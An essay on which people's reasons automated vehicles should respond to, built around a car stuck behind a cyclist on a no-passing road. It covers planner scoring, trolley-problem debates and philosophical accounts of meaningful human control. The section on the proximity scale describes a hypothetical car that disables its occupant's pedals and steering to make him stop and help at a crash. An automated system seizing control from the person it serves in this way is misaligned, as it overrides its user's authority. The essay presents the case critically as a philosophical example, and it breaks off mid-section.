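# Whose reasons should shape how automated vehicles drive: policymakers, drivers and vulnerable road users

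## A car, a cyclist and a line it may not cross

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued for years about how such vehicles should behave, and much of the argument has been about whom a car should hit if a crash is unavoidable. A smaller line of research concerns ordinary traffic, where no one is in imminent danger of dying but people in and around the car want different things from it. The usual example is a car stuck behind a bicycle.

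Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented the example to 18 experts on automated vehicles. In their version, a person is riding to work in an automated vehicle and has an important meeting. At its current speed, the car will arrive in 20 minutes, on time. The road is divided by solid double yellow lines, which traffic may not cross in either direction. The car then comes up behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. No safe passing zone is in view, but the opposite lane is empty for now.

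Something close to this happened when a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, the company's driver-assistance software, obeyed the rule and stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) bases a simulation on the episode and gives two versions of how it ended. In one, a human driver intervenes after a few seconds and overtakes illegally. In the other, a driver further ahead makes the illegal pass.

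### What each party stands to gain or lose

Researchers usually consider three parties: policymakers (the legislators and regulators who make traffic rules and approve vehicles), the person in the car, and the cyclist. The cyclist is what traffic researchers call a vulnerable road user, a term for people on the road without a vehicle body around them, mainly pedestrians and cyclists.

If the car stays behind the cyclist, the policymaker gets full compliance, but the person in the car loses five minutes for every ten spent following. The delay is longer on the simulated road, where the cyclist rides at 5 km/h and the limit is 30 km/h, so a kilometre that should take two minutes takes twelve. Anyone queuing behind the car loses the same time.

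Several of the interviewed experts did not think this suited the cyclist either, since a car that follows closely and never passes can make a cyclist uncomfortable or stressed. The simulation paper even describes following as neglect of both driver and cyclist. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a car thirty metres behind affects a cyclist differently from one five metres behind, and much depends on which distance the software keeps.

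A close pass gives the person in the car nearly everything they want but endangers the cyclist. Each lane of the simulated road is 3.5 metres wide, so a car 1.9 metres wide, passing a cyclist who takes up the outer metre, has about 60 centimetres to spare if it stays in its lane. To leave the cyclist a metre and a half, it has to cross the line by about 90 centimetres. In the simulation, even the tightest pass strays briefly into the opposite lane, so it does not fully satisfy the policymaker either.

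A wide pass gives the cyclist room and gets the commuter to the meeting, but it is the clearest breach of the rule because more of the car is on the wrong side of the road for longer. The three-party version also leaves out a fourth person, the driver who might be coming the other way. Road authorities forbid passing for safety, often where drivers cannot see far enough ahead, and "the opposite lane is empty" can only refer to the part in view. A medium pass gives the cyclist less room than a wide one and crosses the line less, but it still breaks the rule, so no manoeuvre on the list suits everybody.

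### Who is driving

The difficulty of the case depends on whether the person in the car can resolve it by taking the wheel. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but a person must watch the road constantly and be ready to act. At Level 3 the system drives in the conditions it was built for, and the person may attend to something else but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need a person to take over within a certain area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle wouldn't need one anywhere. The person in the car is a driver at the lower levels, but everyone on board is a passenger when none of them can or must drive.

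Five of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed expected the human to take over and pass the cyclist. That solves the commuter's problem and means that a person who can be held accountable breaks the rule, rather than the software. But the moments around a handover are dangerous. A car without a driver also needs a built-in way to decide what to do. When experts assumed that nobody could take over, they turned to other considerations, such as emissions, public acceptance of the vehicles and how the car's behaviour looks to people nearby.

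Such cars are now common in some American cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as next, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it was already providing more than 400,000 rides a week. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a further expansion that began in the last days of October, in places where its cars run with nobody in the driver's seat.

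### How the software picks a path

The planner is the part of the software that works out where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. It generates several candidate trajectories, each of which specifies the car's position and speed at every moment. It uses a model of how the car can physically move, which excludes impossible swerves. It then compares each trajectory with a prediction of where other road users will be at the same moments, and scores it.

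In many planners the score is a sum of penalties for things the designers would rather avoid: coming near another road user, leaving the lane, braking hard, losing time. Each penalty has a weight, and the planner selects the trajectory with the lowest total. In an invented example with only two penalties, following the cyclist scores 0 for lane-crossing and 10 for delay, while a wide pass scores 8 for lane-crossing and 1 for delay. If the two penalties count equally, following totals 10 and passing totals 9, so the car passes. If the designers double the weight on lane-crossing, passing totals 17 and following still totals 10, so the car follows, even though nothing on the road has changed.

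Designers can also discard every trajectory that crosses a solid line before the scoring starts. The car will then stay behind the bicycle however long the delay. Suryana and colleagues think that current planners typically rely on rigid rules of this sort, or on fixed optimisation targets, and that this is why their behaviour sometimes strikes people as obtuse. Some newer systems learn to drive from examples and may have no readable list of penalties. They still trade the cyclist's room against the commuter's time, but the trade-off is harder to find because it sits in the training data and the learned parameters.

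### From crash dilemmas to everyday conflicts

For a long time philosophers and psychologists mostly studied a different kind of case, modelled on the trolley problem. In this thought experiment from the 1960s and 1970s, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. The puzzle seems to become practical when the trolley is replaced by a self-driving car that must either swerve into a wall and kill its passenger or carry on and kill a pedestrian. The Moral Machine, a large MIT project, gathered people's answers to such questions and found marked differences between cultures.

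In 2016, Nyholm and Smids argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that the comparison between the trolley problem and self-driving car accidents fails in three ways. The first is timing. A person at the trolley switch, or a human driver facing a truck, has to decide on the spot, and courts make some allowance for that. A car's designers settle its response beforehand, with time to think and with many people involved, which *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* describes as a critical difference when recounting the argument. The second is responsibility. Trolley cases set aside who is legally and morally answerable, but a real car company cannot. The third is certainty. The deaths in the trolley problem are given, while real driving decisions involve risk. Even in Nyholm and Smids' own example, where a car with five passengers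 faces a heavy truck, swerving is only "likely" to save the five and would "most likely" kill one person.

They objected to the analogy but accepted that collisions are sometimes unavoidable and that someone has to program cars for them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich went further and proposed changing the subject. In an essay for The Conversation, *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, he recalls joining engineers at Stanford and being surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought an easy question. It turned out to involve a conflict between safety and mobility. A car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to stop for a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is too slow to be practical. Any higher speed therefore exposes people outside the car to some danger for the convenience of the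 people inside, and someone has to decide how much danger to allow.

Critics of the crash cases have also pointed out that a true trolley case requires two conditions that can occur together, but less readily than the thought experiments make it seem. The collision must be unavoidable, and the car must still be able to control whom it hits. A car whose brakes and steering have failed probably lacks that control, while a car with working brakes and steering and enough time to select a path may also have enough time to stop.

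Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including that they will never happen and that they pose the wrong question. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, says the usefulness of the comparison is still controversial among philosophers. The cyclist case is worth studying even if trolley cases are useful, because slow cyclists on no-passing roads are common and a theory of whom to hit in a crash is little help in deciding how long a commuter should wait.

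Better safety engineering does not solve the problem either. United Nations guidelines, for example, compare automated vehicles with a model of a "competent and careful" human driver in situations such as another car cutting in. Suryana and colleagues call those situations ethically straightforward, because everyone involved benefits from avoiding the collision. When a car is behind a cyclist, the gains and losses fall on different people. Even if perfect sensors showed exactly where the bicycle was and how much of the opposite lane was clear, the car's designers would still have to decide whether it may cross the line.

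### One choice, repeated

When a human driver meets the cyclist, her decision has very little effect on anyone else. She either decides the lane is clear, crosses the line and gets to her meeting, or stays behind the cyclist and is late. The next driver may do the opposite. If the first driver misjudged the situation, the mistake was hers, and a police officer or a court can deal with it as a single act.

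Every vehicle running the same software responds to the cyclist in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Himmelreich writes in The Conversation that "Algorithms become policy." If one ride in a thousand ran into this situation, a service with 400,000 rides a week would face it 400 times a week, or about 20,000 times a year. Cyclists in that city would then regularly be passed too closely if the software set the passing distance slightly too small, or have cars queuing behind them when they rode slowly if it never crossed the line.

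Repetition also forces precision. A driving instructor can tell a pupil to give cyclists plenty of room, but a programmer who writes an explicit rule has to specify how many metres that means and how much clear road counts as an empty lane. Training the software to imitate human drivers avoids writing these figures down, but the software then also copies behaviour nobody would defend. Himmelreich cites researchers in Portland who found that twice as many cars drove past Black pedestrians waiting to cross as past white ones, and that the Black pedestrians waited a third longer. No one decided on this pattern of prejudice among individual drivers, but a company that shipped it in software would have adopted it, knowingly or not, for its whole fleet.

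The policymaker may already have settled the cyclist case by having the line painted. But lawmakers wrote such rules for human drivers, with their eyesight and lapses in mind, and Himmelreich asks why cars that drive better than people should be subject to them. He also objects to letting engineers decide on the alternative, since the answer concerns everyone who uses the road. Suryana and colleagues approach the same problem through "meaningful human control", the requirement that people, not software, remain in control of an automated system and answerable for it.

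The car behind the cyclist leaves three questions open. Do only the people on that stretch of road have a legitimate claim on how the car behaves, or do those who made the road's rules and those who will encounter the same software elsewhere have one too? What does each of them have reason to want, which may differ from what they would demand in the moment? How should one set of decision rules combine those claims when no available manoeuvre satisfies them all?

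## What it means for a vehicle to respond to someone's reasons

A manufacturer's claim that its car takes account of the commuter, the cyclist and the lawmaker could mean almost anything. Suryana and colleagues define the idea more precisely using a theory of meaningful human control, originally about weapons, that two philosophers at Delft University of Technology published in 2018.

Autonomous weapons, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some critics doubted that such machines could tell civilians from combatants or judge how much force is proportionate, as the laws of war require. Others thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies. Some also worried that when such a weapon killed unlawfully, nobody might meet the usual conditions for blame, because the programmer did not choose the target and the commander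 could not foresee the choice. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The campaign group Article 36 condensed these concerns into a demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and many scholars and governments took up the phrase. But *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) pointed out that its supporters had no detailed theory of what it meant, so engineers and lawmakers could not derive rules from it. Putting a person in the process is not enough. Someone who only presses a button when a light comes on decides nothing, and someone with full power to stop the machine may still lack the training to know when to use it.

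### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory about when people are responsible for their everyday actions. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will, held that a person has the control over an action that responsibility requires if the process behind it lets them recognise strong reasons and act on them in a fairly wide range of circumstances, and if that process is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia lacks this control if he sees that a stranger in the street needs help and knows this is a good reason to go outside, but cannot go. A brainwashed person lacks it even if they respond to reasons well enough, because somebody else installed the process.

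The Delft theory treats a machine as part of the process through which people act. It turns each half of Fischer and Ravizza's account into a requirement on the whole system of people and equipment.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, however much hardware and software lies between those people and the outcome. A system can have behaved well so far without responding to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Their example is an image classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, a car might slow down for cyclists only by detecting the bright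 jackets that most cyclists in its training data wore. It would treat most cyclists properly without tracking their safety, and would fail to slow down for one in a dark coat.

A system has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the cyclist turns off into a driveway, the facts have changed and the car should speed up. If the commuter learns that his meeting is off, the road is the same but he has one less reason to pass, and a car that tracked his reasons would need a way to register that. No machine responds correctly every time, so somebody also has to decide how reliable it must be.

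The definition requires the relevant reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee good conduct. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, and the weapon does what he intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition and that the commander is plainly culpable.

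They suggest that an automated car should always obey all traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of those conventions. A car that applied this strictly would stay behind the bicycle. They also observe that designers can change the road instead of the software, for example by giving automated vehicles separate lanes. A cycle path would also remove the commuter's problem.

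The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame that person for those effects. The term "tracing" comes from cases like that of a drunk driver who is in no state to control the car when it crashes. His responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

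The tracing condition requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. An engineer might know that her software passes bicycles with 60 centimetres to spare, but assume that the driver will step in if that is too close. The driver might accept that he is answerable for the car, but wrongly believe that it leaves more room. Neither of them meets the condition, because each has only one of the two kinds of understanding.

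Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe a way of scoring this condition. Assessors rate everyone involved on a six-point scale for operational control, involvement, understanding of the system and understanding of their own moral responsibility. They take the highest rating anyone achieves on each, and the lowest of those four becomes the system's score. Assessors who followed this procedure literally would miss the problem with the engineer and the driver, because her rating for understanding the system and his for understanding responsibility would both be high. They would have to check separately that the high ratings belong to the same person.

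### The proximity scale

An engineer designing for the tracking condition needs a way to sort the reasons a vehicle might respond to. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) began with John Michon's model, well known in traffic psychology, which divides driving into three levels. A driver plans the trip at the strategic level, chooses manoeuvres at the tactical level, and steers, brakes and accelerates at the operational level. Decisions at the higher levels constrain those below. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, uses overtaking as its example of a tactical reason.

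Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought that Michon's levels, taken as an account of control, set too low a standard. A man who types in a destination and ignores the rest of the trip has a strategic plan that the car carries out, so he would count as controlling the car to that extent, even if he understood nothing of what it did on the way. The model also mostly covers the driver's own reasoning and leaves out everyone else with an interest in the trip.

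They found the missing parts in the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1957 that some intentions are closer to action than others. A burglar opens a door intentionally and enters with the further intention of stealing, while someone else merely intends to go to the cinema tonight. Michael Bratman studied how distal intentions, which concern the future, govern proximal intentions, which concern what to do now. People usually form distal intentions as part of larger plans, resist reconsidering them and tend to avoid other intentions that would conflict with them. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons too, because they also coordinate and structure what people intend from moment to moment.

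The proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they bear on what the vehicle does. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and nearer in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons are more complex and take effect through proximal ones, as when a plan to drive home is carried out through particular turns, lane changes and speed adjustments. According to Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, distal reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy and proximal reasons explain how it applies one.

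How proximal a reason is depends only on its position relative to other reasons, not on how long the vehicle takes to respond. A vehicle on Mars might respond to a controller on Earth after about 14 minutes, but the controller's intention to steer away from a crater would still be the most proximal reason.

Different people typically hold different classes of reason. The scale is continuous, so the classes are a convenience, but for the car behind the bicycle they might look like this:

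| Class of reason | Example | Typical bearer |
|---|---|---|
| Operational (proximal) intention | Steer left now | Driver |
| Tactical intention | Get past this bicycle | Driver |
| Plan (distal intention) | Reach the office on time | Driver or passenger |
| Norm | Do not cross the solid lines | Government |
| Value | People should be able to travel safely | Society |

The cyclist also has reasons at several of these levels, from steering round a pothole to getting home unhurt. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention other road users but focus mostly on drivers, designers, governments and society.

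People often hold a distal reason without any proximal ones. A train passenger plans to reach a certain town by a certain time but has no intentions about speed or track. A robotaxi passenger is in much the same position, so a designer who looked only for the passenger's proximal reasons would find none.

Several reasons can also explain one movement. In the paper's example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She also intends to go home and go to bed early, so that she is rested the next day and can do well in her profession. All of these intentions explain why the car steered right, and all are reasons she has for wanting it to. Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, because one can stretch or compress the explanation of a single action. The explanation of a swerve to the left around the cyclist could likewise extend to the commuter's career,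 and the explanation of the car's staying in lane extends to a legislature's concern for oncoming drivers.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

A vehicle can respond well to one of a driver's reasons and fail to respond to another. In 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path and drove into it, killing the driver. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities, and that the driver had not monitored it properly despite several warnings to take back the wheel.

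Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had discussed the crash mainly in terms of tracing. The driver may have had no training in supervising a partly automated car, and may have overestimated how quickly he could take over. The name "Autopilot" may have misled him about what the car could do. If so, he lacked the understanding that the tracing condition requires, and it would be wrong to hold him fully responsible.

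Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask what the car was responding to. It did well by the standard of the driver's proximal intentions, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal and turned if he had turned the wheel. That would be enough for a car with no automation, but this driver had two reasons that came into conflict. He intended to leave the driving to Autopilot, as his long inactivity showed, and he also intended to arrive safely. The car responded only to the first. It did not detect that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he failed to react to its warnings. It then failed to detect the lorry.

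The point about the lorry adds little to an ordinary accident report. A car with faulty brakes also fails to carry out its driver's wish to arrive alive, and that fault can be explained without a theory of reasons. The point about the inattentive driver is more useful, because it identifies a fault in a car whose controls all worked. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude from it that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control. Better automation can increase control if it makes the vehicle respond to more of the reasons that matter, including a driver's standing wish not to crash, even when he is doing nothing to prevent one.

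### Which reason should win

The proximity scale orders reasons only by their closeness to behaviour, so a designer has to add a rule for which reason should prevail when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule as an illustration, in which the vehicle responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one.

The commuter's intention to steer left conflicts with the rule against crossing the lines. The rule is more distal, so the car stays behind the cyclist, whether the delay is five minutes or an hour. The paper acknowledges that this policy seems to favour safety and social rules over individual freedom, and that a different algorithm could give some proximal reasons priority and leave more control with the user. A car built on such an algorithm might pass the cyclist, even if its designers placed every reason at the same point on the same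 scale.

Two short stories show how far the illustrative rule could go. Lucy has declined to use the autopilot and is driving home in fog when her car takes over and swerves gently round a wreck she has not seen. It overrides her intention to drive straight on in favour of her more general plan to get home safely. John comes to the same wreck with his autopilot on. He knows that he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and pushes the accelerator. The car disables the pedals and the steering wheel, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help. The legal duty to rescue, which is more distal than his plan to go home, overrides that plan. Both cars follow the same rule, but Lucy's served another of her own reasons, while John's served other people's reasons against his will. Many readers will think Lucy's car helped her and find John's alarming.

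The rule also causes problems when distal reasons conflict. A society that forbids crossing the lines may also value cyclists' comfort and people's time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put norms and values together at the far end of the scale. If a value lies further out than a norm, concern for a cyclist who dislikes being followed could take priority over the ban on crossing the lines, and the car would pass her. If the two lie equally far out, the algorithm doesn't determine which takes priority.

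The authors say they are "not necessarily campaigning" for vehicles like John's. Their general claim is that a vehicle under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of its owner or driver, and to some distal reasons of other people in society, as reflected in moral and legal norms. They leave open which reasons these are, calling this a "normative question" that reasonable people, including policymakers, may answer differently. Three years later, Santoni de Sio and colleagues described the choice as mostly a societal process, which nobody can or should standardise once and for all. The scale can help people see what they are choosing between, but on its own it does not show whether the commuter's, the cyclist's or the lawmaker's reasons should prevail.

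Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that the scale can do even this much. He argues that to give every reason a "proximity value", designers would have to invent a common unit for things that may not have one. The objection applies to anyone who treats proximity as a measure of importance. It is weaker against Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proposal, which uses proximity only to compare positions. Reasons can be ordered this way without a unit of importance, but the order does not help designers decide which reasons should take priority.

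### What moves the driver and what counts in favour of passing

So far the word "reason" has covered intentions, plans, norms and values. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the term is then too loose for designers to work with, because what a person intends can differ from what they have reason to do.

Veluwenkamp distinguishes two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts, and on the account he uses, it is a state of mind that combines a belief with a desire. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but lacks the normative reason she thinks she has. Conversely, she could know that it will rain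 but fail to see that this counts in favour of taking one.

Veluwenkamp argues that motivating and normative reasons both occur all along the scale from proximal to distal. A driver can be wrong about whether a turn leads to the motorway exit, and also about whether an early night will help her career.

Earlier work mostly used the motivating sense of "reason" or something close to it. The Delft synthesis, for example, defined moral reasons as all the "intentions, goals and plans" that an agent entertains. Veluwenkamp argues that this separates the tracking condition from the theories of responsibility that made it plausible. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she craves the drug and believes that it will satisfy the craving. Fischer and Ravizza would say that she lacks control because she cannot respond to normative reasons, the facts that count in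 favour of stopping. If the tracking condition rests on the same idea of control, it must also concern normative reasons.

The argument shows that someone who prefers the motivating reading can no longer appeal to Fischer and Ravizza. It also changes the 2018 theory more than the word "ambiguity" suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that the commander's illegal weapon tracked his reasons, though the wrong ones. If only facts that really count in favour of an action matter, his wish to carry out an unlawful attack is not enough, and the weapon probably fails the tracking condition.

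Some philosophers deny that normative reasons are so independent of motivation, and hold that a fact is a reason for someone only if it connects with something the person cares about. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean what the person would care about under ideal conditions, so a system that tracked people's actual desires would still track the wrong thing. Others accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to behave morally. To them, his article shows only that the theory of meaningful human control depends on an assumption about what reasons are.

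The two readings imply different behaviour for a car behind a cyclist. Suppose the commuter is impatient to pass because he believes he will otherwise be late. On the motivating reading, the car should respond to his impatience, among other things, and give it more weight as he becomes more annoyed. On the normative reading, some facts behind his impatience may count in favour of passing, but the impatience itself does not. The time he is losing counts for something, as does any delay to people waiting for him at the meeting. If the meeting has been moved to the afternoon and he has not read the message, he has much less reason to pass, though he is just as impatient. If it has been moved earlier without his knowing, he has more reason to pass than when he left home, even if he feels no impatience.

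The car should not necessarily pass, however. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, but stronger reasons may count against it, such as the danger to the cyclist or to an oncoming driver.

The normative reading clearly works better for people who are not thinking about the car. A cyclist watching the road ahead may not know a vehicle is behind her, so she may have no belief or desire about how much room it should leave. But a close pass could kill her, and that is still a reason to leave room. A defender of the motivating reading could point to her general wish to stay alive, but would have more trouble with a six-year-old on a bicycle who has never thought about passing distances. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns AI agents in general, adopts Veluwenkamp's view for a related reason. Many distal reasons, such as a workplace norm of confidentiality,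 apply to a person because of her role, whether or not she feels moved by them. A traffic rule likewise applies to a driver who is indifferent to it.

A vehicle that responds to motivating reasons is easier to build than one that responds to normative reasons. A car can detect that someone has pressed the accelerator, chosen a "hurry" setting or entered an arrival time, but not how much a late arrival matters. Somebody has to make that judgement in advance, so a company that tried to track normative reasons would in practice track its own engineers' or a regulator's opinions about them.

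Kozlovski supports this worry with two examples. If a man tells his car to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, it seems right for the car to refuse. If a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, his decision is terrible, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. A car that tracked only normative reasons would apparently have to treat both requests alike. One remedy Kozlovski discusses is to set the system's moral limits in advance, so that it stays off lawns except in an emergency and never evaluates a passenger's choice of destination.

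Veluwenkamp could answer that people's freedom to make their own bad decisions is itself a fact that counts in favour of obeying them. That would explain why the casino differs from the flower bed, which belongs to someone else. It would also give some weight to the commuter's wishes when he is behind the cyclist, because he is entitled to decide certain things for himself, though probably not whether to endanger a stranger.

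A harder problem in the same article is that normative reasons may not determine what to do. Raz's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they do not seem exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary in law would not decide the matter. The choice between waiting behind the cyclist and passing her with plenty of room might be similar, since waiting respects the rule, while passing saves time and ends an unpleasant situation for her. Kozlovski describes two ways philosophers think people can choose in such cases. They can make their standard more precise, or they can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. He leaves open whether either would work for a machine. If one did, a designer or legislator would presumably have had to choose the standard or make the commitment first.

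### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

In a second argument, Veluwenkamp accepts the normative reading and considers how it affects responsibility, using a distinction introduced by the philosopher Thomas Nagel between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason contains an essential reference to the person who has it. If I should visit a woman because she is *my* mother, a stranger does not share that reason. An agent-neutral reason contains no such reference. If I should visit her because it would produce a certain amount of happiness, anyone whose visit would produce as much has the same reason. Classical utilitarians, who hold that everyone should do whatever produces the most happiness, treat all moral reasons as agent-neutral.

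The argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in working that out.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

It follows that the theory is incompatible with any moral view on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp supports the opening premise by appealing to the theory's purpose. People began to demand meaningful human control because they feared responsibility gaps. To remove that fear, someone must be responsible, and people must be able to find out who. Suppose a weapon counted as under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. That aim is admirable, but after an unjust killing it would not help investigators identify whom to hold responsible.

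For the claim about the role of tracking, he cites the theory's defenders. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying the bearers of reasons makes it possible to determine who is or could be in control of a system. An earlier paper on lorries in automated convoys went further and treated drivers as fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it can connect a person to a machine's action without a direct causal link.

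The argument depends mainly on the remaining premise. An investigator using the tracking condition to find the responsible person would identify the relevant people, work out each person's reasons, and see whose reasons the vehicle was responding to. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator's reasons are also the designer's. Suppose the car gives the cyclist a metre and a half because a closer pass might injure her. On a utilitarian view, the risk of injury is a reason for everyone, so the car's response to it cannot single out the engineer, the commuter or the lawmaker. Even the commuter's reason for getting to his meeting becomes a reason for anyone to spare him inconvenience. Motivating reasons avoid this problem because they are states of mind, which always belong to somebody.

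The conclusion is a problem only for people who think that *all* reasons are agent-neutral. Someone who believes that parents have special duties to their own children, or that a driver has a special duty not to injure anyone himself, can accept the three premises and keep the theory. Veluwenkamp thinks the conflict is still serious, because many people, including many philosophers, accept some form of consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. It would be strange to ask them to adopt an engineering standard that presupposes their moral theory is false.

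Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the theory can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this means disputing those moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they can no longer rely on the philosophical work on responsibility and have to justify the tracking condition in some other way. Or they can stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility. The vehicle would then have to respond to the relevant normative reasons, whoever has them, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible for the result. Veluwenkamp considers this third option the most plausible.

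The cyclist's case is a further reason to agree with him. If people were responsible for a vehicle to the extent that it tracked their reasons, she would be partly responsible for what a car did if it gave great weight to her safety. Santoni de Sio and colleagues could reply that she does not satisfy the tracing condition, since she neither understands the software nor has any reason to expect blame for it. But then she is blameless because she fails the tracing condition, and the car's responsiveness to her reasons has no bearing on whether she is to blame. If the two conditions are kept separate, designers can give weight to the reasons of pedestrians, children and people who will never own a car without making any of them answerable for how the car drives.

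## Which people have a claim, and on what ground

The tracking condition requires a vehicle to respond to the reasons of the "relevant" people but does not specify who they are. Engineers applying it to a car behind a bicycle usually consider the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) calls these three the key stakeholders in its overtaking scenario. Suryana and colleagues' paper on scoring trajectories uses the same three "for illustration" and adds that the method works for any number of stakeholders.

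That is good enough for a simulation. On a real road, a car may not account for someone its designers left off the list, so the list needs a justification. Here, people have a claim on the vehicle's behaviour if its makers and users would wrong them by ignoring their reasons. A car thief may badly want the car to go faster, but its makers and users do not wrong him by ignoring that wish. The ground of a claim also limits what a person can ask for, and the three parties have different grounds.

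### Authority to make the rules

The policymaker's claim rests on a right to make rules for other people:

1. People who share a road need common rules, because otherwise they would endanger and obstruct one another.
2. Public bodies that answer to those people may make the rules, while companies and individual drivers may not make them alone.
3. When a body with that right makes a rule, the people it covers have a reason to obey, even if they would have written it differently.
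4. Traffic rules cover automated vehicles and the people who build and use them.

The ban on crossing the lines should therefore carry some weight in how the car drives. Few people would dispute the need for common rules, since somebody has to decide which side of the road to drive on. Public bodies' right to make them depends on how answerable those bodies are. Voters can remove a parliament, but they can't remove the roads department engineer who probably chose where to paint these lines. Residents can at least complain about the decision to someone they elect.

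A company that taught its cars to cross solid lines wherever human drivers usually do would not be answerable in that way. Members of the Delft group have objected that designers who copy drivers like this would in effect be legalising a common offence, which is a job for legislators. The premise about obedience is more doubtful. It gives the rule some weight, but a reason to obey can be weaker when obeying does not help the people the rule was meant to protect.

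Officials gain nothing personally when a car stays in its lane, so the argument supports a claim for the rule rather than for them. Suryana and colleagues describe the policymaker's reason as overall road safety, achieved through compliance. The oncoming driver, the cyclist and sometimes the commuter benefit, and the policymaker holds the claim on their behalf. If designers give the rule weight in a planner partly because it protects cyclists, and then weight the cyclist's safety separately, they may count the cyclist's interest twice. The oncoming driver's interest has no separate weight and counts only through the rule.

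### Using the vehicle and answering for it

The driver has two grounds for a claim, which usually go together in an ordinary car and can come apart in an automated one. One is use:

1. The vehicle is making this journey for the person who uses it.
2. When someone acts for another person, that person's aims count in favour of doing it one way rather than another, within the limits of what both owe to others.

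A taxi passenger in a hurry gives the driver a reason to take the quick route, but not to drive on the pavement. The commuter's meeting is a similarly limited reason for his car to take the quick route. The premise about whose journey it is can be false, for instance when a robotaxi company sends a passenger on a detour to collect mapping data. In an empty delivery van, the user is presumably the firm or the customer waiting for a parcel. The premise about acting for someone seems sound, but nearly all the difficulty is in its final clause, which does not specify how much weight designers should give a late arrival against a cyclist's safety.

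The other ground is responsibility:

1. It is unfair to hold people answerable for conduct they cannot influence.
2. The driver is answerable for how the vehicle behaves.

If both premises are true, the driver must have some influence over the vehicle. Hardly anyone rejects the premise about fairness. The premise that the driver is answerable is often true in law for partly automated cars, but a driver can be legally answerable without having much control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who is blamed for events they could not control.

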